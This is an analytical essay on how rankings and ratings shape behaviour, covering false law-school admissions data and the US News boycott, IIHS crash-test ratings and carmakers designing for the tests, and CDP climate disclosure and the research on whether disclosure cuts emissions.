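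Later that year Illinois admitted that its new law students had a median LSAT score of 163, not the 168 it had advertised. It had published false data for six entering classes. The university blamed its admissions dean, Paul Pless, whose salary had nearly doubled as the reported medians rose, according to National Jurist's *Illinois law dean falsified data for the money*. The ABA fined the school $250,000. It faulted the school for setting aggressive targets and for letting one person who stood to gain from meeting them run admissions without anyone checking his figures.

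Villanova and Illinois had sent their false numbers to the ABA, which requires law schools to report such data. This requirement did not prevent the fraud because nobody routinely checked the data at the time.

### How a mathematician checked Columbia's figures

Columbia University entered the US News ranking of universities at 18th in 1988 and had climbed to 2nd by the 2022 edition. To find out why, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wrote *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), which compared what the university had told US News with what it had published elsewhere.

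| Indicator | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure | His source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | online class directory |
| Undergraduate classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% | online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% | college bulletin |
| Faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | filing with the federal government |
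| Students per faculty member | 6 | about 8 to 11 | published enrollment and faculty counts |

Checking the class sizes took the most work. Thaddeus made a spreadsheet of the courses in arts, sciences and engineering, with the enrollment in each. Under the rules, a class counts only if at least one undergraduate takes it, but the directory doesn't show who is enrolled. So he calculated each percentage twice, first assuming that none of 939 advanced classes had undergraduates and then that all of them did. The true figure should lie between the two results, and the one Columbia reported was far outside that range.

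The full-time faculty figure was much easier to check. Columbia reported 173 part-time faculty outside the medical school to US News and 1,662 to the government. Part-time faculty are usually counted as one-third of a full-time member, so the government figures give a full-time share of 1,583 / (1,583 + 1,662/3), or 74.1%.

Public records were not always reliable either. Columbia reported to the government that it spent $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year listed $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government report, yet total spending was the same in both. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had counted much of the cost of treating patients as instruction.

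He also found that Columbia's graduation rate, though accurate, left out many of its students. US News follows the government's method, which excludes transfer students, and more than 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates were transfers. In one entering class, 85% of transfers graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Including transfers would have lowered Columbia's rate to 92% and its rank on that indicator from 6th to 26th.

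In June 2022 Columbia said it would not submit data that year while it reviewed its figures. In September US News ranked it 18th, down 16 places. The provost, Mary Boyce, conceded that the university had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. No court has found that Columbia lied. The drop doesn't measure how much the errors had helped Columbia, because US News had to rank it without a new submission. Thaddeus called the new rank ridiculous too, and Columbia later left the ranking altogether.

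Thaddeus used only public sources, and US News could have compared the two counts of part-time faculty itself. Any rater that accepts self-reports without auditing them can miss false data in the same way, including those that send companies questionnaires about their emissions. A rater doesn't need to audit everyone. If US News had audited a random tenth of schools each year, and the audits always detected false data, a school that lied for four years running would have had a 34% chance of being caught. Without audits, honest schools lose places to dishonest ones. Thaddeus notes that universities that admitted to having some faculty without doctorates had put themselves at a disadvantage.

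### The law schools walk out

On November 16, 2022, Yale Law School, which had ranked first every year, announced that it would stop giving data to US News. *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (Gerken, 2022) gives the reasons. US News in effect counted graduates as unemployed if they were studying for another degree or if Yale was paying them to work in public interest jobs for a year or more. It also ignored programs that forgive the loans of graduates in low-paid jobs. Because entrants' test scores and grades made up 20% of a school's overall score, schools spent scholarship money on high scorers instead of students in need.

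Harvard left the same day, according to *'Profoundly flawed'* (Hurtado and Maglione, 2022). Berkeley followed a day later, then Stanford, Columbia and Georgetown. Thirteen of the top 15 schools had joined the boycott by December 10, and 42 schools had joined by February. More than sixty eventually took part, according to LawFuel's *Yale Dethroned* (2026). Five schools publicly declined, including Chicago, then ranked 3rd, and Cornell, ranked 12th.

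Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott* describes how US News defended itself in an open letter and a full-page newspaper advertisement. US News argued that students need a reliable way to compare schools when tuition is soaring. That is a fair point, since a school's own brochure is a poor substitute. Eric Gertler, the executive chairman of US News, also suggested that top schools wanted to be free to admit students with lower scores if the Supreme Court restricted affirmative action. The timing is consistent with this, and a school whose medians fell would have lost rank. But even if the schools had that motive, it would not make Yale's complaints about fellowships wrong.

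US News also conceded many of the substantive points. Morse and Salmon talked with more than 100 deans and other law school representatives, then announced in *Plans for Publication of the 2023-2024 Best Law Schools* (January 2023) that they would rank every school using the data the ABA makes public, whether or not the school answered the survey. They promised full credit for full-time, long-term fellowships funded by schools, and for graduate study. Later that month US News dropped student debt and spending as ranking factors. The older weights below come mostly from Morse and Salmon's letter, and those for 2026 from Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026).

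| Indicator | Before the boycott | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Survey of academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Survey of lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |
| Student debt | 5% | none |
| Other | 4% | 8% |

Schools that did not participate lost only the more detailed profile that US News offered to those that did. A penalty like Leapfrog's would have been risky for US News. Russell Korobkin, then interim dean at UCLA, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the rankings would lose credibility if the top 15 schools suddenly dropped to 50th.

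The change on fellowships lets a rich school buy a better employment rate. Espeland and Sauder had found schools giving their own graduates temporary work so that they would count as employed, which is a good reason to discount school-funded jobs. The new rule excludes short-term and part-time work, but a school with 200 graduates a year could still raise its rate by five percentage points by paying ten jobless graduates $60,000 each for qualifying year-long posts, or $600,000 in total. US News has no easy way to tell such posts from Yale's competitive fellowships.

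### Where the boycotters rank now

The table shows the 13 law schools from the old top 15 that boycotted the rankings. The ranks come from TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) and ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*.

| School | 2022, before the boycott | 2023 | 2026 |
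|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Columbia | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Harvard | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Penn | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| NYU | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Virginia | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Michigan | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Duke | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Northwestern | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Georgetown | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| UCLA | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Of the 13 top-15 law schools that joined the boycott, seven rank higher in 2026 than before it, five rank lower and one is unchanged. The average change is close to zero, so there is no sign that US News punished them. Of the two top-15 schools that kept cooperating, Chicago rose one place and Cornell fell one.

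The new formula explains the changes in rank better than the boycott does. Derek Muller, a law professor who models the rankings, notes in TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to 5* (2026) that US News treats all qualifying jobs alike, so a graduate at a leading firm counts no more than one in a much less sought-after job. This hurts Yale, whose graduates get unusually good jobs. Employment also varies more from year to year than reputation does. Cornell fell to 18th in 2025 and returned to 13th in 2026, when Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places. The ranking now reflects jobs and bar exam results more than it did, but applicants have more reason to ignore a one-year change.

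For the 2026 edition, 157 of 198 schools answered the survey. The other 41 may not all be protesting, and US News can rank them anyway. In a poll by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige over the last couple of years, up from 51% in 2023 but down from 62% in 2025. Admissions officers work for the schools being ranked, so the poll is weak evidence of what applicants think.

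## Insurers' crash-test ratings for cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that rates cars sold in the United States, produces most of its own data by buying cars from dealers and crashing them. A carmaker therefore can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to answer a survey. Columbia and Temple could mislead US News because it relied on their figures. According to *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025), three insurance associations that together represented 80% of the American car insurance market founded IIHS in 1959. Insurers still pay for it, and it has published crash-test ratings since 1995.

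### How IIHS tests and rates a car

IIHS's *About our tests* describes three kinds of crash. In the moderate overlap front test, a car travels at 40 mph and 40% of its width hits a crushable aluminum barrier, which resembles an offset head-on collision between two similar cars. In the small overlap test, 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. The structures that absorb most of the energy in a frontal crash are in the middle half of the front end, so a small overlap crash largely misses them and can push the wheel back into the footwell. In the side test, a 4,200-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the car at 37 mph.

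Engineers then measure intrusion, meaning how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit. They read the sensors in the dummies and study how the dummies moved. Greasepaint on a dummy's head shows what the head touched, and a near miss counts against the car because a taller or shorter person might have been hurt. The car receives a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The dummies' injury readings aren't quite an outcome measure, because no real person was in the crash, but they are much closer to one than a hospital's account of its own hand-washing policy.

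IIHS has given its Top Safety Pick award since the 2006 model year, and a higher award, Top Safety Pick+, since 2013. For 2026, both require good ratings in all three crash tests and at least acceptable headlights on every version of the model, according to IIHS (2026). Both also require automatic braking for pedestrians, and the higher award adds a test of braking behind other vehicles. A car has to pass every test, so a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another, as it can in a hospital's weighted composite score. By March, 63 models had qualified.

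The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run the government's own crash tests since the late 1970s and gives cars one to five stars. In its frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier with its full width at 35 mph. This test is harder on seat belts and airbags, while the IIHS frontal tests are harder on the car's structure because a smaller part of it has to absorb the energy. Federal safety standards separately set a legal minimum.

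Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), carmakers can submit video, photographs and sensor readings from their own crash tests for several of the ratings. IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so outsiders can't recheck the results. It doesn't accept carmakers' data for headlights or the current moderate overlap test. A company with no IIHS track record can submit only a passenger-side small overlap result, and only after the car has earned a good driver-side rating in IIHS's own test. IIHS can buy any car on the market and repeat the crash test, which makes submitting false data riskier than reporting false class sizes was for Columbia.

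### Do better-rated cars kill fewer drivers?

Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) was an early test of the ratings. Part of it compared the two drivers in head-on crashes between a good-rated vehicle and a similar poor-rated one, so road and weather conditions were the same for both. The odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the good-rated vehicle, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between such vehicles, the difference was 34%, which was not statistically significant.

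IIHS now cites larger studies. The table shows how much less likely drivers of higher-rated vehicles were to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The 33% figure comes from a bulletin by HLDI, an IIHS affiliate that analyzes insurance data.

| Original test | Crashes counted | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | head-on, with a similar vehicle | 46% | 33% | 33% |
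| Side | left side | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Driver-side small overlap | any frontal crash | 12% | 11% | 5% |

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains the last row. Researchers divided driver deaths by police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, then adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study included many crashes that the test was not designed for. IIHS expects the benefit in small overlap crashes to be much larger, which is plausible but unmeasured. In these results, the difference between a good and an acceptable rating is tiny for a buyer.

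In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated that improvements in five tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS's own staff produced this estimate. Careful people may also choose safer cars, which could inflate such estimates. The researchers found some sign of this, as people in vehicles with less than a good rating were less likely to wear seat belts, so they calculated results for belted and unbelted people separately.

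Their method starts with effectiveness (*E*), the percentage by which the death rate per registered vehicle is lower in good-rated vehicles than in all others. It then asks how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen:

lives saved = deaths × *E* × (share good now − share good at first) / (1 − *E* × share good now)

Suppose 1,000 belted people die in side crashes in a year, and the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from 20% to 90%. Schumacher and colleagues put *E* at 0.47 for this group, so the formula gives 1,000 × 0.47 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.47 × 0.9), or about 570 lives saved.

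The estimate's weak point is its assumption that carmakers would have made none of these improvements without IIHS. Federal standards for side protection and roofs became stricter in the same period, and NHTSA was publishing its own star ratings. Schumacher and colleagues try to remove some of these other influences by leaving out newer vehicles that lack airbags or stability control, but they don't adjust for drivers' age or vehicles' weight. Their total is better read as an estimate of what stronger cars achieved, regardless of who prompted the changes. IIHS (2026) also advertises a nearly 900-fold return, based on $538 billion in benefits from $600 million of insurers' money. This leaves out what carmakers, and eventually their customers, paid for the stronger cars.

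### How quickly carmakers responded

Carmakers have improved their results on every major test, as IIHS's counts show. The first row is based on IIHS's *Who we are*, and the starting point for automatic braking comes from IIHS (2024).

| Test | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap, original | 1995: about half marginal or poor | virtually all good |
| Side, original | 2003: about one in five good | about 90% good by 2012 |
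| Driver-side small overlap | 2012: about 10% good, 40% poor | virtually all good by 2023 |
| Braking behind other vehicles, updated | April 2024: 3 of 10 small SUVs acceptable or good | March 2026: over 77% of 2026 models acceptable or good |

One reason is that an award sells cars. Duong and Scott, two economists outside IIHS, studied new-car sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Safe cars may sell well because they are good in other ways, so the economists made use of IIHS's almost yearly changes to its award criteria, which can cause a model to gain or lose the award even if its test results stay the same. They found that a Top Safety Pick raised demand for a model by about 11%, holding individual test results constant. Part of this increase probably comes from advertising, since carmakers and dealers promote the award, just as hospitals promote their ranks.

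A bad rating may hurt sales less than a good one helps them. IIHS surveyed dealers after its 2013 small overlap results for small SUVs. According to *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Subaru dealers reported more interest in the Forester, which had done well, and higher sales. Interest in the Jeep Patriot, which had a poor rating, didn't change, and neither did its sales.

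### The small overlap test and the passenger side

When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, it crashed cars only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. This created a natural experiment in which the two sides of a car had the same maker, model year and price, but only the driver's side affected the rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports what happened when engineers crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All seven had good driver-side ratings.

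| Model | Passenger-side rating | Passenger side compared with driver side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | similar structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | acceptable | nearly identical structure |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | acceptable | slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | acceptable | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | marginal | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
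| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

Six of the seven did worse on the passenger side, but only four had a much weaker structure there. The Encore missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS suspects that their makers used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

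Some asymmetry would exist even without ratings, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. But IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the moderate overlap test on the right side of the car. The RAV4's right side was weak in the small overlap test, which no other organization ran and which IIHS rated only on the driver's side. Two cars are a small sample, and the moderate overlap test is easier on the car's outer edges, but this is still good evidence that carmakers were designing for the tests.

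Strengthening only the driver's side did protect drivers better, so it was not gaming in the usual sense. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix that side first if doing so let them improve more models quickly. But buyers who saw a good rating had no way to know that it applied only to the driver's seat.

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. FenderBender (2018) reports that the next year IIHS required at least an acceptable passenger-side result for its higher award, and that five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests earned good ratings. The Ford Escape was one of the exceptions. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that the Escape's side airbags failed to deploy properly and that its front passenger faced a high risk of hip injury. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

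The effect on deaths is much less certain. Schumacher and colleagues estimated that a good passenger-side rating was 3% effective at preventing deaths among belted people and 16% among unbelted people, for a total of 185 lives saved by 2024. They counted deaths among everyone in the front row in all kinds of frontal crash, which would hide much of any benefit to passengers in right-side crashes.

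### The back seat

The moderate overlap test had a similar gap for 27 years, because its only dummy sat in the driver's seat. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (IIHS, 2022) gives the results for 15 small SUVs, all rated good in the old version. In the new version, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor.

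Rear passengers used to be less likely to die than people in front, because the greatest danger was the collapse of the front of the cabin. Carmakers then strengthened the cabin and gave the front seats airbags and belts that tighten at the start of a crash, then let out some webbing to protect the chest. They added these airbags and belts less often in the back. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onward, belted people in the back have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than belted people in front. This compares the two rows, so it doesn't mean that back seats have become more dangerous.

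The back seat provides weaker evidence than the passenger side that carmakers design for the test. Every car has a driver, so a carmaker with a limited budget might have started with the front seats even if nobody published ratings. But carmakers did respond once IIHS rated the back. Around 60% of the 2025 models it tested earned acceptable or good ratings, according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*. The Nissan Kicks got a poor rating at first, then a good one after Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026. IIHS (2026) announced in October that the car had earned a Top Safety Pick. Minivans have been slower to improve, and none had won a 2026 award by March.

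### Why the ratings work, and whose interests they serve

Cars are mass-produced, so the one IIHS buys is nearly the same as the one a customer buys. Raters can't buy and test a hospital in this way. Leapfrog's test of prescribing software comes close, but hospitals have to agree to take it. Outside testers of AI models can buy access only to models that a company has released. Crash tests are also linked unusually directly to harm. IIHS chose the small overlap test after finding that small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good moderate overlap ratings.

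IIHS also drops or replaces tests that have become too easy, since a rating that every car earns doesn't help buyers choose between them. In 2021 it introduced a side test with 82% more energy than the old one, because most people who still died in side crashes in good-rated vehicles had been in crashes more severe than the old test. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, when virtually all vehicles earned a good rating and regulators had tightened the federal standard.

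Insurers have a reason to fund crash tests because they pay when their customers get hurt. Employers had a similar reason to found Leapfrog. When carmakers request a test outside IIHS's regular schedule, they pay only for the vehicle, so IIHS can publish a poor rating without losing a major source of income.

Insurers also care about claims that have little to do with survival. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains and strains are the most common injuries in insurance claims (IIHS 2025). It also rates systems that prevent low-speed backing crashes, which seldom cause serious injuries but are among the most common insurance claims. IIHS runs the backing tests only when it has time, and drivers also want to avoid sore necks and dented bumpers. This therefore looks more like a slight bias in priorities than a conflict of interest. Carmakers have some influence too. *Future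 test programs and supplemental information* shows that IIHS revised the draft of a new whiplash test after feedback from the industry.

The ratings also leave out a car's weight. In a frontal test, a heavier car hits the barrier with more energy, so buyers can compare its rating only with those of cars of similar weight. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* warns that a small car with an award may protect people less well than a bigger car without one. Including weight would better inform buyers who care only about their own survival, but Duong and Scott argue against it because a heavier car protects its own occupants while putting people in other cars at greater risk. They cite research showing that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. They estimate that if ratings included weight, each 100-pound increase in the average weight of cars on the road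 would lead buyers to choose cars about 7 pounds heavier.

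## CDP climate questionnaires and corporate emissions

CDP, founded in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies for their emissions figures on behalf of their investors and customers, whom the companies want to please. No rater can measure a whole company's emissions directly, the way IIHS can buy a car and crash it. A large manufacturer burns fuel at hundreds of sites, buys electricity from many utilities, and sells products that also release carbon dioxide when people use them. Outsiders can estimate the total, but only the company has the fuel bills.

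CDP was a charity for most of its history. In June 2026, it announced that it would become a commercial company backed by the private equity firm Permira, alongside a separate nonprofit, the CDP Foundation (CDP, 2026). Holder (2026) reported on December 1 in *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities* that the change was complete. The company runs the questionnaires and scoring.

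### Who asks and who answers

Thirty-five investors signed CDP's first request in 2002. For the 2026 round, CDP (2026) counted more than 540 financial institutions with over $110 trillion in assets, down from 640 with $127 trillion in 2025. The 2026 signatories asked more than 43,000 organizations to respond. In 2025, more than 270 large buyers also asked roughly 45,000 of their suppliers to respond.

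More than 22,100 companies answered CDP's questionnaires in 2025, nearly 11,000 of them using a shorter version for small and medium-sized firms. They accounted for almost two-thirds of the world's stock market value and included 75% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 97% of Japan's Nikkei 225. But in 2022, more than 29,500 companies that CDP asked to disclose either did not respond or gave too little information to score, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022). The unraveling argument's prediction that nearly every company will disclose is therefore fairly accurate for the largest listed companies but poor for the rest.

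CDP gave those 29,500 companies an F, but it now marks such companies "Did not disclose." CDP's *FAQs* explain that the label covers companies that ignore a request from investors and "is not a reflection of a company's environmental stewardship." The new label avoids the main problem in the Leapfrog case, where invented scores looked like real results. But it is probably less embarrassing than an F, so it gives a reluctant company less reason to answer.

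### How CDP turns answers into a letter

The questionnaire asks about governance, strategy, risks, targets and emissions, which it divides into three standard categories. Scope 1 covers emissions the company releases itself, for instance from its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, which for a carmaker includes the exhaust of the cars it sells.

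CDP grades climate change, forests and water security separately. Each grade belongs to one of four levels:

| Grade | Level | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| D− or D | Disclosure | complete answers |
| C− or C | Awareness | an assessment of how environmental issues affect its business |
| B− or B | Management | evidence that it is acting on those issues |
| A− or A | Leadership | best practice, such as a public plan consistent with 1.5°C of warming |

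A company moves up only if it earns enough points at one level and meets every "essential criterion" for the next. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a company earns 95% of the disclosure points, 85% of the awareness points and 70% of the management points. It would normally get a B. But if it leaves out one item that CDP treats as essential for the management level, it gets a C, however good its other answers are. IIHS's awards work similarly.

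Software marks most of the answers, and outside firms trained by CDP help to mark the free text. Both rely almost entirely on what the company has written. A company gets points for reporting its emissions, having them checked and setting a target, so the score consists largely of process measures. A cement maker that emits millions of tons a year can outscore a software company that emits very little but fills in the form carelessly. CDP tells companies that the overall score reflects the quality and maturity of their disclosure rather than their absolute environmental performance.

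CDP released its 2026 scores on December 2. Kommersant's *CDP оценила экологичность бизнеса* (2026) counts 1,032 organizations on the A List, which names those with an A in at least one of climate, water and forests. They make up 6% of the more than 17,000 companies that CDP scored, a total given in Steelcase's (2026) announcement of its own first A. Only 5% of companies got an A for climate, 2% for water and 0.3% for forests. Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026) adds that 39 companies, including Danone and L'Oréal, got an A in all three, and that a quarter of companies got a C or D for climate.

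Kyodo News' *CDP 2026年スコア、サステナビリティが引き続き経営の重要課題であることを示す* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank SMBC ties loan rates to CDP scores and that the soap and cosmetics maker Kao borrows on better terms because of its high grade. In Japan, 48% of the companies in the Nikkei 225 earned an A. By contrast, CDP forbids companies listed in India to share their scores publicly within the country or use them in investment analysis, in order to comply with Indian rules on credit rating agencies.

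### Do requests make companies disclose?

The largest study of this is by Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal, in *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*. They followed more than 7,000 public companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. CDP publishes the names of its signatories, so they could calculate how much of each company's stock signatories held. Companies in which signatories held a larger share were more likely to answer CDP's questionnaire.

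Investors who care about the climate may buy shares in companies that already disclose, which would produce the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues therefore also looked at changes in ownership that plausibly had nothing to do with a company's climate record, and the result held. This is good evidence that investors' requests cause some disclosure. It doesn't show that the signature alone causes it, because a big shareholder that signs may also raise the subject in meetings or vote against directors.

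Shareholders can press companies more publicly by filing proposals, which put a demand to a vote at the annual meeting. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan (2021) found that S&P 500 companies that faced environmental proposals between 2010 and 2016 went on to disclose more about their climate risks to CDP. The effect was larger when the sponsor was an institution such as a pension fund, and larger still when that institution tended to hold its shares for a long time. Activists choose their targets, so some of these companies may have been about to disclose anyway. But Erin Reid and Toffel (2009) found that companies were also more likely to answer CDP after shareholders had filed proposals against *other* companies in their industry, which a company's own plans are less likely to explain.

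Customers can put more pressure on a supplier than most shareholders can, because they can take their business elsewhere. Jira and Toffel (2013) used data on CDP's supply-chain requests to thousands of suppliers in 49 countries. Suppliers were more likely to answer when more of their customers asked and when those customers seemed committed to using the answers. Under the same conditions, they also gave fuller answers and were more willing to publish them. The study was observational, and suppliers with many large customers differ from others in ways that could affect the results, such as having staff who can fill in the form. Still, the result about buyers' commitment makes sense, since a supplier has little reason to work on answers that its customers won't use.

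### Do emissions fall afterward?

Cohen and colleagues describe two ways that answering a questionnaire might indirectly reduce a company's emissions. Investors can use the answers to press its managers for cuts, or they can sell shares in heavy emitters, and the possibility of a sale gives managers a reason to cut emissions first.

Studies of disclosure and corporate emissions have produced quite different results. Cohen and colleagues found that emissions fell after companies disclosed. Bolton and Kacperczyk, in "Firm Commitments" (2021), found that emissions fell at companies that set targets, but that the effect on total corporate emissions was small. Matisoff, in "Different Rays of Sunlight" (2013), found no effect. "Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?" (2022) found that some participants' emissions rose.

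| Study | Companies | Method | Result for emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | over 7,000 in 51 countries, 2003–2020 | several tests, including matching companies around their first disclosure | lower after disclosure |
| Bolton and Kacperczyk | listed companies worldwide, 2005–2019 | four years before a target against four years after | lower at companies with targets; small effect overall |
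| Matisoff | plants in the United States | plants of participants against matched plants | no change in emissions, intensity or output |
| *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* | S&P 500 | response to the threat of federal climate rules, 2011–2016 | higher at companies with carbon management but no outside audit |

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to take part. An electricity company that has already decided to close a coal plant may start answering CDP because it will soon have good news to report. Its emissions will then fall after it discloses, even if the questionnaire had no influence on the closure. Matching can account for traits researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but not for unpublished plans. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe their result on emissions as an association.

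Researchers who compare a company's emissions before and after it first discloses also often have to use a data firm's estimate for the earlier years. If the estimate is 1.0 million tons, based on the industry average, and the company then reports 0.9 million, its emissions appear to have fallen by 10% even if they haven't changed. These errors are unlikely to cancel out across companies, because companies that emit less than their estimates have more reason to disclose.

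Matisoff's study is less exposed to this problem. He needed emissions data for plants whose owners had never answered CDP, so his figures could not depend on the questionnaire. His null result therefore deserves some weight. But he published it in 2013, and CDP began scoring companies only in 2010, so he tested the questionnaire more than the grades. His results also cover only plant emissions in one country, and companies can cut emissions elsewhere.

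Bolton and Kacperczyk examined what happened to total corporate emissions when companies set targets, either reported to CDP or under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which CDP helped to found and which checks targets against climate science. Setting a target is a bigger step than answering the questionnaire, so it should have a larger effect. Companies that set targets did reduce their emissions further, and those that reported targets to CDP made greater reductions than those that joined SBTi. But these companies had tended to emit less to begin with, which limits the effect of their cuts on the total. For example, if companies with targets produce a tenth of all corporate emissions and cut them by an extra 10%, the total falls by only 1%.

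The heaviest emitters were the least likely to commit. When they did, they more often chose intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or revenue. A steelmaker that cuts emissions per ton by 20% but doubles production meets such a target while emitting 60% more. Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that the biggest emitters may hold out until governments make reductions compulsory. They also note that many commitments were recent and may not yet have had time to work.

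The S&P 500 study groups companies by what they told CDP. As a source of pressure on companies with high emissions, it uses the Clean Power Plan, federal rules for power stations that the Supreme Court blocked in 2016. Total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management practices but had not had their figures audited or taken other advanced steps. Basic transparency was associated with lower emissions per unit of activity by one measure. A growing company can emit more in total while emitting less per unit of activity. Companies that measure more of their operations each year will also report higher totals, so part of the rise may reflect better accounting. Consumer businesses took part at high rates whatever their emissions, which the study calls "cheap talk."

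Together, these studies suggest that companies willing to answer and set targets may cut their emissions somewhat more than others do. They provide much weaker evidence that CDP has changed the behavior of the largest emitters. None of them isolates the effect of the letter grade. A company that cut its emissions after answering might have done so because it had measured them for the first time, because its investors read the answers, or because it wanted to move from a B to an A.

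### What happened when Britain required disclosure

When the law requires disclosure, researchers can study its effect without the bias that arises when companies choose whether to disclose. Since 2013, British-incorporated companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In a 2021 paper in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared how emissions changed at these companies and at similar companies elsewhere in Europe, and attributed the difference to the law. They estimated that it reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant loss of profit margin.

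The figures come from the European Union's carbon market, which requires factories and power stations to have their emissions verified, so a company could not produce the result by changing how it filled in a form. The main worry is that other British policies changed too. In April 2013 Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations, and researchers have to separate its effect from that of the reporting rule.

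Most of these emissions were already public, plant by plant, in the carbon market's register. The new rule made companies add them up and report the total to shareholders. This fits the finding from hospital report cards that information has more effect when it is easy to understand. It also helps explain Matisoff's other result, that mandatory reporting programs run by American states had no more effect on plants' emissions than CDP did, since a legal duty to report may do little if nobody looks at the figures.

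The British estimate is a useful benchmark for CDP, although it does not show what the same law would do elsewhere. An 8% reduction across all the companies a rule covers, including the reluctant ones, lowers emissions more than the same percentage reduction among volunteers who emit relatively little. But 8% is still small compared with the cuts most climate targets require.

### Investor pressure without a questionnaire

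Climate Action 100+, an alliance of investors formed in December 2017, tests the next step in CDP's theory. Its members choose more than 100 of the world's largest corporate emitters, rather than waiting for companies to volunteer, and press each one directly to cut emissions, disclose its climate risks and make its board responsible for them.

The companies have responded with promises. By the alliance's own count, about half of them in early 2021 had an ambition to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning they would remove or offset whatever they still emitted. By late 2023, about three-quarters did. Many companies outside the alliance's list made the same promise in those years, so the increase cannot all be due to the pressure.

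Evidence of lower emissions is much harder to find. Vaska Atta-Darkua and colleagues (2023) studied institutions that joined climate initiatives for investors and found that these institutions cut their portfolios' emissions mostly by moving money into cleaner companies. There was little sign that they had persuaded companies to emit less, even after Climate Action 100+ began. When a pension fund sells its shares in a cement company, its portfolio becomes cleaner, but someone else then owns the shares and the company keeps making cement.

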